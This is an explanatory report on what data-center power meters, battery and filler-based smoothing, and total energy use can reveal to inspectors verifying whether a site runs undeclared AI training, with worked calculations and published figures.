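# Power and thermal evidence of AI training that survives smoothing

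## What a power meter can show about AI training

In a training run, thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months adjusting a large AI model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model does well on a body of data. These chips, or accelerators, are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). A big run draws tens or hundreds of megawatts, and the chips turn almost all the electricity they draw into heat. Researchers have therefore asked how much an outside inspector could learn about a data center's computing from its electricity supply and its heat.

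The clearest sign of training is a swing in power that repeats about once a second. The swing also disturbs the electricity grid, so data center operators now remove much of it in software, on the chips or with batteries, which is called smoothing. Residual evidence is what an inspector can still measure about the computing after smoothing: total energy, a load that stays high day and night, interruptions that last minutes, and the heat that has to leave the building.

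### Training and inference as loads

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site that draws up to 150 megawatts and holds 83,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. Each GPU has a power limit of up to 1.2 kilowatts.

In a training run the GPUs work in lockstep. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, describe the repeating cycle, called an iteration. Each GPU runs the model on its own portion of a small batch of data and works out how the weights should change to reduce the error. The GPUs then exchange these proposed changes (the gradients) and combine them, so that every copy of the model receives the same update before the next iteration begins. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that no accelerator can start a new step until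 every other has finished its share of the current one, so one slow chip delays all the rest.

In each cycle, a GPU runs close to its rated maximum power while computing and can fall close to its idle level while exchanging gradients. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, assume that computing fills 55 to 80 percent of each cycle. Estimates of how far the power drops vary widely. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on damping these swings, puts the drop at 80 to 95 percent of a large cluster's load within a fraction of a second. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, put the low point at 20 to 25 percent of full power. The simulated runs in Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, dip by an average of only 30 percent of their peak. Some of the spread probably comes from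 software, because a run that overlaps communication with computing idles less. Choukse and colleagues note that most runs still pause substantially at the end of each iteration.

The pace of the cycle, or iteration cadence, also varies between runs. Kimpson and colleagues let it range from 0.5 to 1.5 cycles a second. The Virginia utility Dominion recorded a slower pace on its own network, about 0.40 cycles a second, in measurements lasting a year. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026), the swings at first looked like a grid stability problem, until the long record showed that they came from the computing workload. Instruments outside the building can therefore detect the rhythm, at least where nobody has smoothed it away.

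Training's power swings show up at the site's meter because the chips' power use rises and falls together. If N chips each vary by the same amount in step, the site's power varies by N times that amount. If they vary independently, most of the changes cancel, and the total varies by only about √N times that amount. For 10,000 chips, the synchronized swing is about 100 times larger. An ordinary cloud data center runs millions of small, unrelated jobs, so it is close to the independent case, and its load drifts over minutes or hours.

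Inference, the other main use of accelerators, means running a finished model to answer requests. The software that serves a model adds requests to the batch and removes them at every step, so the amount of work changes without a fixed rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues model inference this way, but they reason from how serving software schedules its work, chose the size of the fluctuations themselves, and had no measurements from a facility to check the model against.

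Over longer periods, training looks steadier than inference. Mughees and colleagues describe training as thousands of accelerators running at or near rated power for several days to several months, a load that at hourly resolution resembles that of a large industrial plant. Inference load follows user demand, so it has marked daily and weekly patterns.

### The inspector's problem

Ardestani and colleagues say their cluster can run either training or inference. An inspector who counts the GPUs in such a building learns what the site could do but very little about what it is doing. Suppose the operator's declared work (the computing it says the site is doing) is only inference. The inspector must judge whether the site also runs hidden training, using instruments the operator does not control.

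That condition rules out the most convenient data, the detailed power logs that operators already keep. An operator with something to hide could alter them, and even unaltered readings can be wrong. Ardestani and colleagues found that the power supplies in their racks consistently overstated consumption, so they correct those readings against sensors further upstream. Kimpson and colleagues instead propose a meter that clamps around an input cable and that the operator cannot tamper with, although the operator still controls everything the chips run.

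Metering a whole data center is cheaper than metering each chip, but less precise. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole site, whereas precise readings from each chip could require changes to the design of the servers. A whole-site reading combines the power used by the accelerators with that used by everything else in the building, and it does not always show why the load changed. For example, a slowdown in computing and a switch to backup supply can look identical at the grid connection (Cheerla and Yogarathnam). Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

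The idea of monitoring compute did not originally involve power meters. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, drew on nuclear inspection to propose that each chip's firmware occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips and ask the operator to account for the snapshots. Shavit saw no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was running a training job or something unrelated, such as a climate model.

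In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) listed ten methods, including energy monitoring, which converts the measured energy reaching a site into an approximate number of arithmetic operations. They thought that such coarse measurements might catch only large violations. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered using power draw and similar measures to tell training from inference, but judged many such methods easy to fool, for instance by running training 20 percent slower so that it resembles inference. They proposed recording a baseline while an inspector has temporary access to the code, and comparing later readings with it. Baker and colleagues made external sensors one of six layers of verification in their 2025 report, alongside measures such as network taps and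 whistleblower programs.

These proposals run together three questions that the same meter reading may answer very differently.

- How much computing did the site do?
- What kind of computing was it?
- Does it match what the operator declared?

Energy bears most directly on the amount. Baker and colleagues write the number of operations as power multiplied by the chips' energy efficiency, added up over time:

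operations = ∫ P(t) · e(t) dt

Here P is power in watts and e is the number of operations that the chips complete per joule. The meter measures P, but e is hard to determine because it depends on the number format, the traffic to and from memory, the clock speed and the temperature. Baker and colleagues add that the share of a chip's capacity in use can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, and conclude that there is no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation from outside. An inspector might hope for an upper limit on the amount of computation, or a short list of possible amounts, one for each kind of work the site might have been doing.

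Total energy use in megawatt-hours cannot distinguish training from inference, because both can use the same amount. Evidence of the kind of work has to come from how the load changes over time. The best-known attempt uses classifiers that rely on the load's one-second cadence. Kimpson and colleagues assume in their base case that this cadence passes from the chips to the meter unchanged, but smoothing breaks that assumption.

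Checking whether a site's work matches its declaration is different from detecting training, because the declaration may include training. A site with permission for one small run could carry out a much larger one, and correctly detecting training would not expose it. An inspector can also sometimes find a mismatch without knowing what the forbidden work looks like. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) does this by comparing a chip's current with recordings of permitted work.

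### Power, energy and overhead

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, and energy is power added up over a period. A site that draws a steady 60 megawatts uses 1,440 megawatt-hours in a day, and so does a site that averages 60 megawatts but peaks at 100 in the evening. Load factor is average power divided by maximum power over the period, so it is 1.0 for the first site and 0.6 for the second. A training run whose power swings every second has a lower load factor on a fast meter than on one that reports hourly averages, so comparing the load factors of two sites means little unless both are measured at the same interval.

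Power readings also depend on which equipment the meter covers. IT power goes to the servers, storage and network. Facility power also includes cooling and the electrical losses on the way to the servers. The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy used by the whole facility divided by the energy used by its IT equipment. Mughees and colleagues calculate that at a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2, overhead takes 9.1 to 16.7 percent of the site's energy. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports a higher industry average of 1.52, with new large facilities routinely at 1.3 or lower.

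A small error in PUE can change an inspector's estimate of the number of chips by thousands. If a site's meter reads 100 megawatts, a PUE of 1.2 leaves about 83 megawatts for IT equipment, and a PUE of 1.3 leaves about 77. The difference of 6.4 megawatts could run about 5,300 GB200 GPUs at their full 1.2 kilowatts each, counting only the chips' own power. Overhead also rises in hot weather, which raises the reading even if the chips are doing no more work. Meta's planners allowed 2.7 megawatts for IT equipment and 0.3 megawatts for cooling and other mechanical systems on each main switchboard, but Ardestani and colleagues found that the mechanical share could briefly exceed the planned level in summer.

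Not all IT power goes to computing. Some is lost in conversion inside the racks and on the circuit boards. Mughees and colleagues put these losses at 4 to 6 percent in the rack power supply and 8 to 12 percent in the voltage regulators near the chip. Processors, memory and fans also use some of the power.

### From one second to several weeks

Training can leave marks on at least five timescales.

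| Timescale | What happens | What a meter may record |
|---|---|---|
| About a second | The GPUs compute, then exchange gradients | A regular swing |
| Seconds to minutes | The run saves a copy of the model | A short dip |
| Minutes to hours | A component fails or slows; the run restarts | A long drop, or a lower level for a while |
| A day | Training continues regardless of users; inference follows them | A flat profile, or a daily rise and fall |
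| Weeks | The run goes on near full power | A large energy total |

The saved copy is a checkpoint, from which the run can restart after a failure. While the GPUs write it, much of their computing hardware sits idle. *EasyRider* reports that a checkpoint, restart, fault or communication stall interrupts work in large clusters every few minutes, often unpredictably.

Some faults slow a run without stopping it. Each iteration waits for the slowest GPU, so an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow the whole job. Kimpson and colleagues cite earlier work in which such faults cut throughput by tens of percent for anywhere from tens of seconds to hours.

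Cooling equipment works harder in the afternoon heat, so a whole-site meter may show a modest daily rise even when the chips draw constant power.

Smoothing acts mainly on the first row of the table, partly because longer dips need more storage to hide. A battery must make up the missing demand for as long as the dip lasts. For a 50-megawatt dip, that takes about 7 kilowatt-hours over half a second, about 4,200 over five minutes, and 400,000 over an eight-hour night. Equipment that easily smooths the iteration cadence may therefore do little to hide a long restart.

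Grid rules also give operators less reason to remove slow changes. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that the utility Southern Company limits a site's swings to 10 megawatts between 0.1 and 5 hertz, a band that starts at one cycle every ten seconds. When a load falls gradually and stays low for five minutes, the change is mostly at frequencies below that band. Some utilities also limit how fast a load may rise or fall, which slows a change but doesn't keep the load from reaching its new level.

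An operator who wants to hide training, not just satisfy the utility, can also keep the GPUs busy with pointless arithmetic during the interruption. This fills the gap in the load but adds to the total energy used. A battery cannot hide that total over weeks either, because it returns only the energy it took in, minus losses, and any energy the chips used from the metered supply still passed through the meter.

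## Smoothing systems in use and the traces they leave

When thousands of GPUs pause together, an operator can keep the load level by using the spare power for extra arithmetic, or by storing it in a battery and drawing on it when the GPUs resume. Meta runs extra arithmetic at its 150-megawatt site. A Stanford group has built EasyRider, a single-rack power supply that stores the power. Both systems flatten the one-second swing, but they leave different traces for an inspector to measure.

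### The range of methods

Choukse and colleagues, who come from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, compared software, chip-level controls and storage in the rack.

The Firefly software monitors each GPU's activity about every millisecond and starts a series of matrix multiplications when activity drops. This filler work could raise a GPU's power draw to its rated maximum, and it slowed training by less than 5 percent. Firefly also needed a considerable number of CPU cores to process the constant readings. Oracle has built similar software, which uses a millisecond-scale activity signal that Oracle describes in *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*.

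Nvidia built power smoothing into the hardware of its GB200 chip. The operator sets a minimum power level, a maximum rate of rise and fall, and a "stop delay", which is how long an idle chip stays at the minimum before it ramps down. An interruption therefore leaves little trace unless it outlasts the stop delay, in which case power ramps down. The minimum can be at most 90 percent of the chip's rated power, while brief peaks reach 110 percent, so a swing of up to 20 percent of rated power can survive. Choukse and colleagues point out that a 100-megawatt job could not meet a utility's 10-megawatt limit on swings with this feature alone. A fast meter might still detect a swing of many megawatts at a site that relied on it.

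Storage wastes the least energy and can meet the tightest limits, but it is less suited to slow changes in power. Choukse and colleagues found that high frequencies are easier to filter out than low ones, and that smoothing the long ramps at the start and end of a job would take a very large store. They doubted that this capacity would pay for itself, since such ramps are rare. They recommend rack storage for the regular swings, and filler or the chip's own controls for the ramps.

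### EasyRider: a battery in the rack

EasyRider sits between a rack of GPUs and the line that feeds the row. Capacitors and inductors absorb changes shorter than about 50 milliseconds, and a battery handles longer ones. Electronic circuits set the battery's current directly from the measured rack current, with no software in between, according to this rule:

di_B/dt + β·i_B + di_R/dt = 0

Here i_R is the current the rack uses, i_B is the current flowing into the battery (negative when it discharges), and β is the fastest change that the grid operator allows, as a fraction of rated power per second. The current from the grid, i_G, is the sum of i_R and i_B. Substituting gives

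di_G/dt = β·(i_R − i_G)

so the grid current closes the gap to the rack's current at a rate proportional to the gap that remains. The prototype uses β = 0.1. After a sudden drop in the rack, the draw from the grid covers 63 percent of the change in 10 seconds and 95 percent in 30, which matches the transition time of about 30 seconds that *EasyRider* reports.

The same equation gives the depth of the dip that a pause leaves upstream. A half-second pause appears at about 5 percent of its true depth, a 30-second pause at 95 percent, and a five-minute pause at essentially full depth.

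How much the battery stage smooths a regular cycle depends on how the cycle's frequency compares with β/2π, or about one cycle every 63 seconds. The battery stage cuts a once-a-second swing to about a sixtieth of its size, passes more than 99 percent of a ten-minute cycle, and passes part of the swing at frequencies in between. The main test trace, which the Stanford group took from Choukse and colleagues, has its largest dips about every 22 seconds. By this formula, roughly a third of the main component of that cycle would remain.

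The prototype can deliver 10 kilowatts, far less than a modern AI rack uses. The group tested it with a scaled-down version of that trace and with power readings from a small language model it trained on two old Titan X GPUs. The power drawn from the supply never changed by more than 10 percent of rated power per second, and variations faster than two cycles a second stayed under the limit the group had set.

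They also projected the result to a 40-megawatt cluster by scaling up measurements from a job on Nvidia H100 GPUs. About 400 seconds into that trace, a computing fault cuts the load at 193.7 megawatts per second. The companion hardware paper, *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), shows the same trace with the ramp limited to 2 megawatts per second, so the fall takes about a minute. If the load stays down longer than that, an outside meter still records the whole drop, but it can't show how abruptly the fault began.

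EasyRider's battery is much larger than this job requires. The sizing rule in the paper is

E ≥ ε·P / (γ·β)

where P is the rack's rated power, ε the largest drop as a fraction of P, and γ the fraction of the battery that the operator is willing to use. For a 10-kilowatt rack that can drop by 80 percent, with the battery kept between 40 and 60 percent charged to slow its aging, the rule gives about 0.11 kilowatt-hours. The prototype has a 74 amp-hour battery, which holds about 7.4 kilowatt-hours at the roughly 100 volts that Jensen and colleagues give. That is about 67 times the requirement. The group made it oversized on purpose, and smoothing uses less than 1 percent of its capacity.

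The control circuit sets the 30-second limit. With different settings, the same battery could absorb an 8-kilowatt drop for nearly half an hour starting half charged, if it could charge fast enough. A 40-megawatt cluster built from 4,000 such units would hold about 30 megawatt-hours, while one that followed the sizing rule would hold less than half a megawatt-hour. An inspector should therefore count the installed kilowatt-hours and give little weight to what the operator says the batteries are for.

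### Meta's filler work

Meta's engineers first considered software that would start filler only when power was about to fall. Ardestani and colleagues rejected one version because it would have required major changes to PyTorch, the software framework the training code uses. Another version would have relied on power readings, but Meta's arrived too slowly. The rack power supplies average power over one second and log it every few seconds, so a one-second dip is over before the reading is logged.

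The filler is a small program that runs all the time, sending instructions to the parts of the GPU that multiply matrices. It works only on numbers held in the processor's registers, so it takes no space in the GPU's main memory or shared cache. The program times its own instructions and treats a slowdown as a sign that training needs the same hardware. It then withdraws from that part of the chip, and speeds up again when training pauses.

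The filler draws nearly 800 watts per GPU on its own and slows training by less than 3 percent. Ardestani and colleagues report that it "completely mitigated" the pulses from training on a region-scale cluster, but they give no figure for any remaining ripple. Some ripple could have remained because the filler draws less than the 1,020 watts Meta allows each GPU, although the exchange of gradients also uses power and narrows that gap.

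Filler can hold up a GPU's power draw indefinitely, whereas a battery eventually fills up or runs out. The filler stops only if the chip or its server stops running, for example because it has failed or lost power. Meta's version, which users switch on with a single setting, presumably also stops when the training software crashes, unless the operator runs it separately.

### Burned energy and shifted energy

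Filler shows up as higher total energy use. Suppose a GPU spends three quarters of each cycle computing at 1,000 watts and the rest communicating at 300 watts, for an average of 825 watts. Filler that lifts the communication phase to 800 watts raises the average by 15 percent, to 950 watts. Across Meta's 83,000 GPUs, that adds about 10 megawatts, or 250 megawatt-hours a day.

A battery that smoothed the same GPU's power draw to its average would pass about 130 watts through storage. If it lost a tenth of that in charging and discharging, the average draw would rise by 13 watts, or less than 2 percent.

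The published comparisons support this, although none comes from a full-size cluster under controlled conditions. Choukse and colleagues simulated the GB200's power floor on a real training trace and found that a floor at 90 percent of rated power raised total energy use by 10.5 percent. In the Stanford group's test on the two Titan X GPUs, EasyRider used 19 percent less energy than filler. That test was short, and the filler needed about 41 seconds to warm up, so the saving could be quite different over a run of several weeks.

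An inspector who infers the amount of computing from total energy use will therefore get a higher figure at a site that uses filler. A meter cannot separate filler from useful arithmetic, because both are matrix multiplications on the same hardware. Choukse and colleagues considered using a lower-priority but useful job as the filler, but preferred artificial work mainly because saving and restoring a real job's state takes time. An operator who claims that some share of the energy went to filler needs separate evidence, such as inspection of the software.

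The cost is unlikely to deter an operator with a strong reason to hide something. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 250 megawatt-hours cost $25,000, while *EasyRider* puts the price of a single GB200 rack at about $3.7 million.

### Why slow changes take more storage

How long an event a battery can hide follows from a short calculation. Take a load that swings smoothly around an average P₀:

P(t) = P₀ + A·sin(2πt/T)

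The amplitude A is the distance from the average to the peak, so the full swing is 2A. T is the period. To keep the meter at P₀, the battery must supply everything above the average for half of each period, and it recovers the same amount in the other half. The usable energy it needs is the area under one half-wave:

E = ∫₀^(T/2) A·sin(2πt/T) dt = A·T/π

Smoothing a swing with an amplitude of 15 megawatts and a period of one second takes 4.8 megajoules of storage, or about 1.3 kilowatt-hours. With a period of one day, it takes 115 megawatt-hours, or 86,400 times as much. The slower swing needs more storage, but the battery and its electronics must handle 15 megawatts in both cases.

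The energy needed for filler also scales with time, and less favorably. Filler can only add load, so it has to raise the whole curve to the peak. That takes A·T of energy in every period, or 360 megawatt-hours a day in the example, which the site can't recover.

To smooth a sudden drop in power, a battery must absorb energy equal to the drop's depth times its duration, or about 12 megawatt-hours for a 70-megawatt drop lasting ten minutes. It needs that much unused capacity when the drop begins, and faults come without warning. If the operator keeps the battery half charged so that it can either charge or discharge, as EasyRider's controller does, its total capacity must be about 23 megawatt-hours. The operator can release the stored energy slowly afterwards. Releasing 12 megawatt-hours over a day lowers the meter reading by only half a megawatt, which would be hard to notice at a large site.

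An inspector can rearrange these formulas to calculate how long a drop or how slow a swing a battery can smooth. A battery with usable energy E that starts empty can cover a drop of depth D for at most E/D. The slowest swing of amplitude A that it can flatten has a period of πE/A. Both results hold only if the battery can charge and discharge fast enough. A battery with a 20-megawatt limit leaves 50 megawatts of a 70-megawatt drop visible from the start, however much energy it can hold.

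Batteries installed only to meet grid rules would usually be too small to mask changes in load fully. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alberta's grid operator limits changes in load to 10 megawatts a minute, while Denmark's allows up to 60. Slowing a sudden 70-megawatt drop to Alberta's rate takes about 4 megawatt-hours of storage, because the battery must absorb 70 megawatts at first, then steadily less until it reaches zero after seven minutes. Denmark's rate takes about 0.7 megawatt-hours. Both are well under the 12 megawatt-hours needed to hide the full drop for ten minutes.

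Control methods also tend to let slow changes through. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (You, Lou and Yang, 2026) simulates a site-level system that acts on the difference between the load and its average. A supercapacitor, which responds quickly but stores little, handles the fast part of each swing, and a battery handles most of the rest. The simulation averages the load over the whole period, but the paper notes that a working system might use a slowly updated moving average instead. A lasting change in load would then gradually move the average, and the storage would stop opposing the change.

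### Batteries at real sites

Some sites already have enough storage to hide events that last hours. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, lists 119 Tesla Megapack batteries with a combined power of about 120 megawatts, alongside 300 megawatts of grid supply, at what appears to be Colossus 1. Colossus 1 is the first large data center of Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). Cleanview doesn't list how much energy the batteries store, but Tesla North's *xAI Taps $375M in Tesla Megapacks to Power Colossus II* (2025) gives the capacity of the newest model, the Megapack 3, as 5 megawatt-hours. At that capacity, the 119 batteries would store 595 megawatt-hours, but the total could be lower because the installed units may be older.

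Two other batteries give a sense of scale, though neither is known to smooth a data center's load. S&P Global (2025) describes a battery at a Nucor steel mill in Arizona as one of the largest in the United States on a customer's side of the meter. Teslarati's *Zuckerberg’s Meta taps Musk’s Tesla for massive clean energy project* covers a planned solar farm near Cheyenne, Wyoming, with a much bigger battery.

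| Battery | Power (MW) | Energy (MWh) | Longest drop it can cover at full power | Largest daily swing it can flatten (amplitude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucor steel mill | 50 | 200 | 4 hours | 26 MW |
| Colossus 1 | about 120 | at most 595 | at most 5 hours | at most 78 MW |
| Cheyenne solar project | 200 | 1,600 | 8 hours | 200 MW |

The last two columns follow from the formulas above and assume that the operator can use the full capacity, without losses, at the right moment. For the Cheyenne battery, power limits the daily swing.

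On these figures, the Colossus 1 batteries could cover a 70-megawatt drop for up to eight and a half hours. They could also use a fifth of the ceiling capacity to flatten a daily swing of 15 megawatts above and below the average. So although slow events are generally hard to hide, a site with a battery this large could hide them. Masking would leave less of the battery available for backup or for steadying on-site generators, but the operator would already own the equipment.

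How much of a load swing a battery can smooth also depends on the size of the site. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that xAI's second Memphis site has 946 megawatts of IT power. If all that computing stopped, a battery with Colossus 1's power rating could make up only about 13 percent of the missing load. Tesla North reports that xAI bought $375 million worth of Megapacks for Colossus 2, but an inspector would need their ratings in megawatts and megawatt-hours.

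An inspector also has to know whether a battery is on the data center's side of the meter. The Cheyenne battery would not mask the data center's power draw if it fed the grid through its own connection. The inspector should count backup batteries inside the building and any storage built into the racks. Storage affects when electricity enters the site, but the chips still give off heat as they work.

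### What a fast meter can still detect

Partial smoothing may leave more of the one-second rhythm than its designers would expect. In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues tested this by simulating a meter at a data center, so all their detection rates come from synthetic data. The part of the model that represents training uses published measurements, but its original developers could not check it numerically against a real facility because operators keep such records private.

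In the simulation, one large training run takes 90 percent of the computing equipment's peak power, and a few smaller training and fine-tuning jobs take the rest. At the comparison site, inference replaces the large run. The detector cuts each five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency. It then looks for unusually strong variation whose frequency shifts only slowly from one piece to the next, so it can follow a run whose cadence drifts. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency caught 98 percent of steady runs but only 59 percent of runs whose cadence drifted by a typical 0.1 cycles a second.

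When the operator did not try to hide its training runs, the tracking detector caught at least 96 percent of them at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. That rate applies to each five-minute recording, so a site that was not training would set off about three false alarms over the 288 recordings in a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested a rule that combines evidence over many recordings, with a target of one false alarm per thousand runs.

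The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averaging, detection falls to 32 percent, because the high and low phases of a one-second cycle cancel out. Hourly or 15-minute billing records are useless for detection.

To represent partial smoothing, Kimpson and colleagues weakened a band of frequencies near the cadence:

- Removing half the signal lowered the detection rate by at most 0.02.
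- Removing 90 to 100 percent at 1.0 to 1.2 cycles a second, near the middle of the range, lowered it to between 0.45 and 0.63.
- The same treatment at 0.8 cycles a second left it at 0.80 or above.

Even completely removing the signal at one frequency did not defeat the detector, because training runs have different cadences and the filter weakened those further from that frequency much less.

These results do not carry over directly to EasyRider or to Meta's filler. EasyRider weakens every frequency in the detector's range, not just a band within it. The detector compares each frequency with its neighbors, so it might still pick out the rhythm unless the signal fell below the meter's own noise. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much filters of this general type weaken the signal. But they measured detection only for the narrower band, so it is unclear from their results whether the detector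 would find training behind a rack battery.

The rhythm is also weaker evidence of training than the detection rates suggest. In a separate test with simpler simulated loads, Kimpson and colleagues applied several decision rules to five non-training loads with a similar cycle, such as inference requests arriving in regular bursts. Every rule labeled each load as training in at least 97 percent of recordings. They also studied ways an operator could deliberately disturb a run's rhythm. Some lowered detection considerably, but the most effective ones made training substantially less efficient.

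A store that flattened the load completely would erase the signal at that meter. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate this case, but by the formula above, a swing of 15 megawatts either side of the average would require only 1.3 kilowatt-hours of storage. The larger difficulties are that the electronics must handle the full swing, every cycle loses energy, and the store wears from charging and discharging about once a second for weeks.

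The inspector can place a second meter between the store and the chips, where the load still swings. A meter on the store itself would also work, because the store has to charge and discharge in time with the training. Either meter can stay well away from the computing equipment if one battery serves the whole site, but the inspector would need instruments inside the racks if each rack has its own battery, as in EasyRider. Filler is harder to counter because it levels the power that the chip itself draws, so moving the meter closer does not recover the one-second swing.

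## Total energy as a limit on computing: the A100 experiment

Smoothing changes when electricity enters a site, but the chips still need energy for every operation. The total they use over several weeks therefore sets a ceiling on the computing they can have done:

N ≤ E / r_min

Here N is the number of arithmetic operations, E is the energy that reached the chips, and r_min is the lowest energy per operation those chips can achieve. Engineers usually give energy per operation in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule.

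The energy ceiling is hard to evade, but it is loose. It also doesn't show how much hidden computing could run alongside the work an operator has declared, which matters more at a working data center. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) derived a limit on that amount and measured it on Nvidia's A100 GPU. The paper, by the same three researchers who built the detector that follows training's one-second rhythm, concluded that a power meter alone constrains hidden computing only weakly.

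### A 100-megawatt site over 90 days

If a site's IT equipment draws 100 megawatts for 90 days, it uses 216 gigawatt-hours, or 7.8 × 10¹⁴ joules. Converting that into a number of operations requires knowing the chips' energy per operation. In *Joule is FLOP*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) measured the energy Nvidia's B200 uses for matrix multiplications, which make up most of the arithmetic in training. In one test case, their program used 381 millijoules to multiply two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices of 8-bit numbers. That takes about 1.1 × 10¹² operations (8,192³ steps, each with one multiplication and one addition), so each operation used about 0.35 picojoules.

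At 0.35 pJ, the site's ceiling is 2.2 × 10²⁷ operations. For comparison, Kimpson and colleagues cite US Executive Order 14110, which for a time required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The ceiling is 22 times that threshold, and a site computing at the ceiling rate would pass the threshold in four days.

Other published figures give different ceilings:

| Chip and number format | Energy per operation (pJ) | Ceiling for 90 days at 100 MW | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
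|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 0.52 | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 6 days |
| B200, 8-bit | 0.35 | 2.2 × 10²⁷ | 4 days |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 0.63 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 7 days |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 0.14 | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | 40 hours |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 0.07 | 1.1 × 10²⁸ | 20 hours |

*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) uses the H100 value to model inference. The value is an estimate for the chip's arithmetic alone. The Rubin values come from Nvidia's listed throughput for a 100-megawatt "AI factory" with 40,000 Rubin GPUs. Dividing 100 megawatts by that throughput gives the energy per operation if every chip runs at its listed peak.

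The rows are not fully comparable, because the H100 and B200 figures count only the GPUs and leave out everything else in the building. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA · Blackwell*, for example, gives Nvidia's GB300 chip a power limit of 1.4 kilowatts but an "all-in" power of 2.12 kilowatts. If only two thirds of the power reaches the chips, the ceiling falls by a third.

The number format makes a bigger difference. By Nvidia's figures, a Rubin site can do almost nine times as many 4-bit operations as 16-bit ones with the same power, and Nvidia rates the 4-bit format for training as well as inference. An inspector who assumed 16-bit arithmetic would set the ceiling much too low if a hidden run used 4-bit numbers.

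The same arithmetic gives the minimum energy for a run of a given size. At Rubin's listed 4-bit efficiency, 10²⁶ operations take about 2 gigawatt-hours, or an average of 0.9 megawatts for 90 days. At the B200's measured 8-bit efficiency, they take 9.6 gigawatt-hours, or 4.5 megawatts. A site that used less than the relevant figure cannot have done a run of that size by itself in that time. Total energy can therefore rule out such a run at small or nearly idle sites, but a site drawing 100 megawatts could perform many times 10²⁶ operations in the same period.

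### Corrections to the total

A meter at the site boundary does not measure the chips' energy directly. The two are related by

E_chips = E_grid + E_generated + (S_start − S_end) − E_losses − E_other

where E_generated is electricity from generators on the site, S is the energy held in batteries at the start and end of the period, E_losses is what storage and power conversion waste, and E_other covers cooling and the rest of the equipment. The ceiling stays valid as long as the inspector counts every source of supply and does not subtract too much.

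Smoothing affects two of these terms, but neither changes the ceiling much over 90 days. Storage losses raise the grid reading without adding any computing, so ignoring them makes the ceiling slightly too high, which is safer than too low. Stored charge could matter more, because a battery that starts full and ends empty supplies energy that the grid meter doesn't record during the period. But even a 595-megawatt-hour battery, the most that Colossus 1 might have, holds only 0.3 percent of the site's 216 gigawatt-hours. Over a single day the same battery could supply a quarter of the site's energy, so short observation periods need a reading of the battery's charge. Filler operations count towards the ceiling like any others.

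Generators on the site are a more serious problem. A 20-megawatt generator that the inspector does not know about would add 43 gigawatt-hours over the 90 days, a fifth of the total. The inspector can meter each generator or place the meter downstream of where all the supplies join.

To account for cooling, the inspector should assume the lowest plausible PUE, to avoid setting the ceiling on computing too low. Measuring the heat carried away by the coolant could narrow the range of plausible PUE values.

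### Multiplying power by efficiency

Baker and colleagues (2025) proposed estimating the computing done, which would be more useful than a ceiling. An inspector would compare the power-times-efficiency estimate with the operations in the declared work, and an estimate far above the declared total would suggest hidden computing. They suggested inferring efficiency from measurements such as temperature, active chip-hours and perhaps magnetic fields, and thought the errors might be small for any given workload.

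Measurements on newer chips partly support that hope. Liu and colleagues tested how well a single fixed energy per operation predicts the energy used by large matrix programs on the B200. The predictions were off by 5.9 percent on average and by 25 percent at worst. Their own model cut the average error to 0.7 percent by counting each kind of operation and data transfer. But those counts come from on-chip counters, which an inspector cannot trust if the operator controls the machine.

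Efficiency varies far more between workloads. A large matrix multiplication reuses each number many times after fetching it from memory. Other programs reuse numbers less, so they use more energy on fetching. By the coefficients in *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, reading one 16-bit number from an H100's main memory takes as much energy as about 360 operations. Software quality also affects efficiency. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, ran the same image-recognition models on B200 and B300 GPUs and found that average power ranged from 36 to 97 percent of the chip's rated limit. With the model ConvNeXt-Base, the B200 processed 8.8 images per joule and the newer B300 only 2.9. The arithmetic per image was essentially the same, so the B300 used about three times as much energy per operation. They could not tell whether the cause was immature software for the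 B300 or the time lost in starting many small programs.

A power reading may therefore give only a list of possible amounts of computing. Baker and colleagues point out that an operator could exploit this. Suppose one server could have done either 100 operations of workload A or 200 of workload B, and a second server could have done either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator could run the 200-operation workload on each server but declare the 100-operation one. The declared work would match the power readings, and half the computing would stay hidden. Baker and colleagues would counter this by accepting only claims that assign work to servers nearly efficiently.

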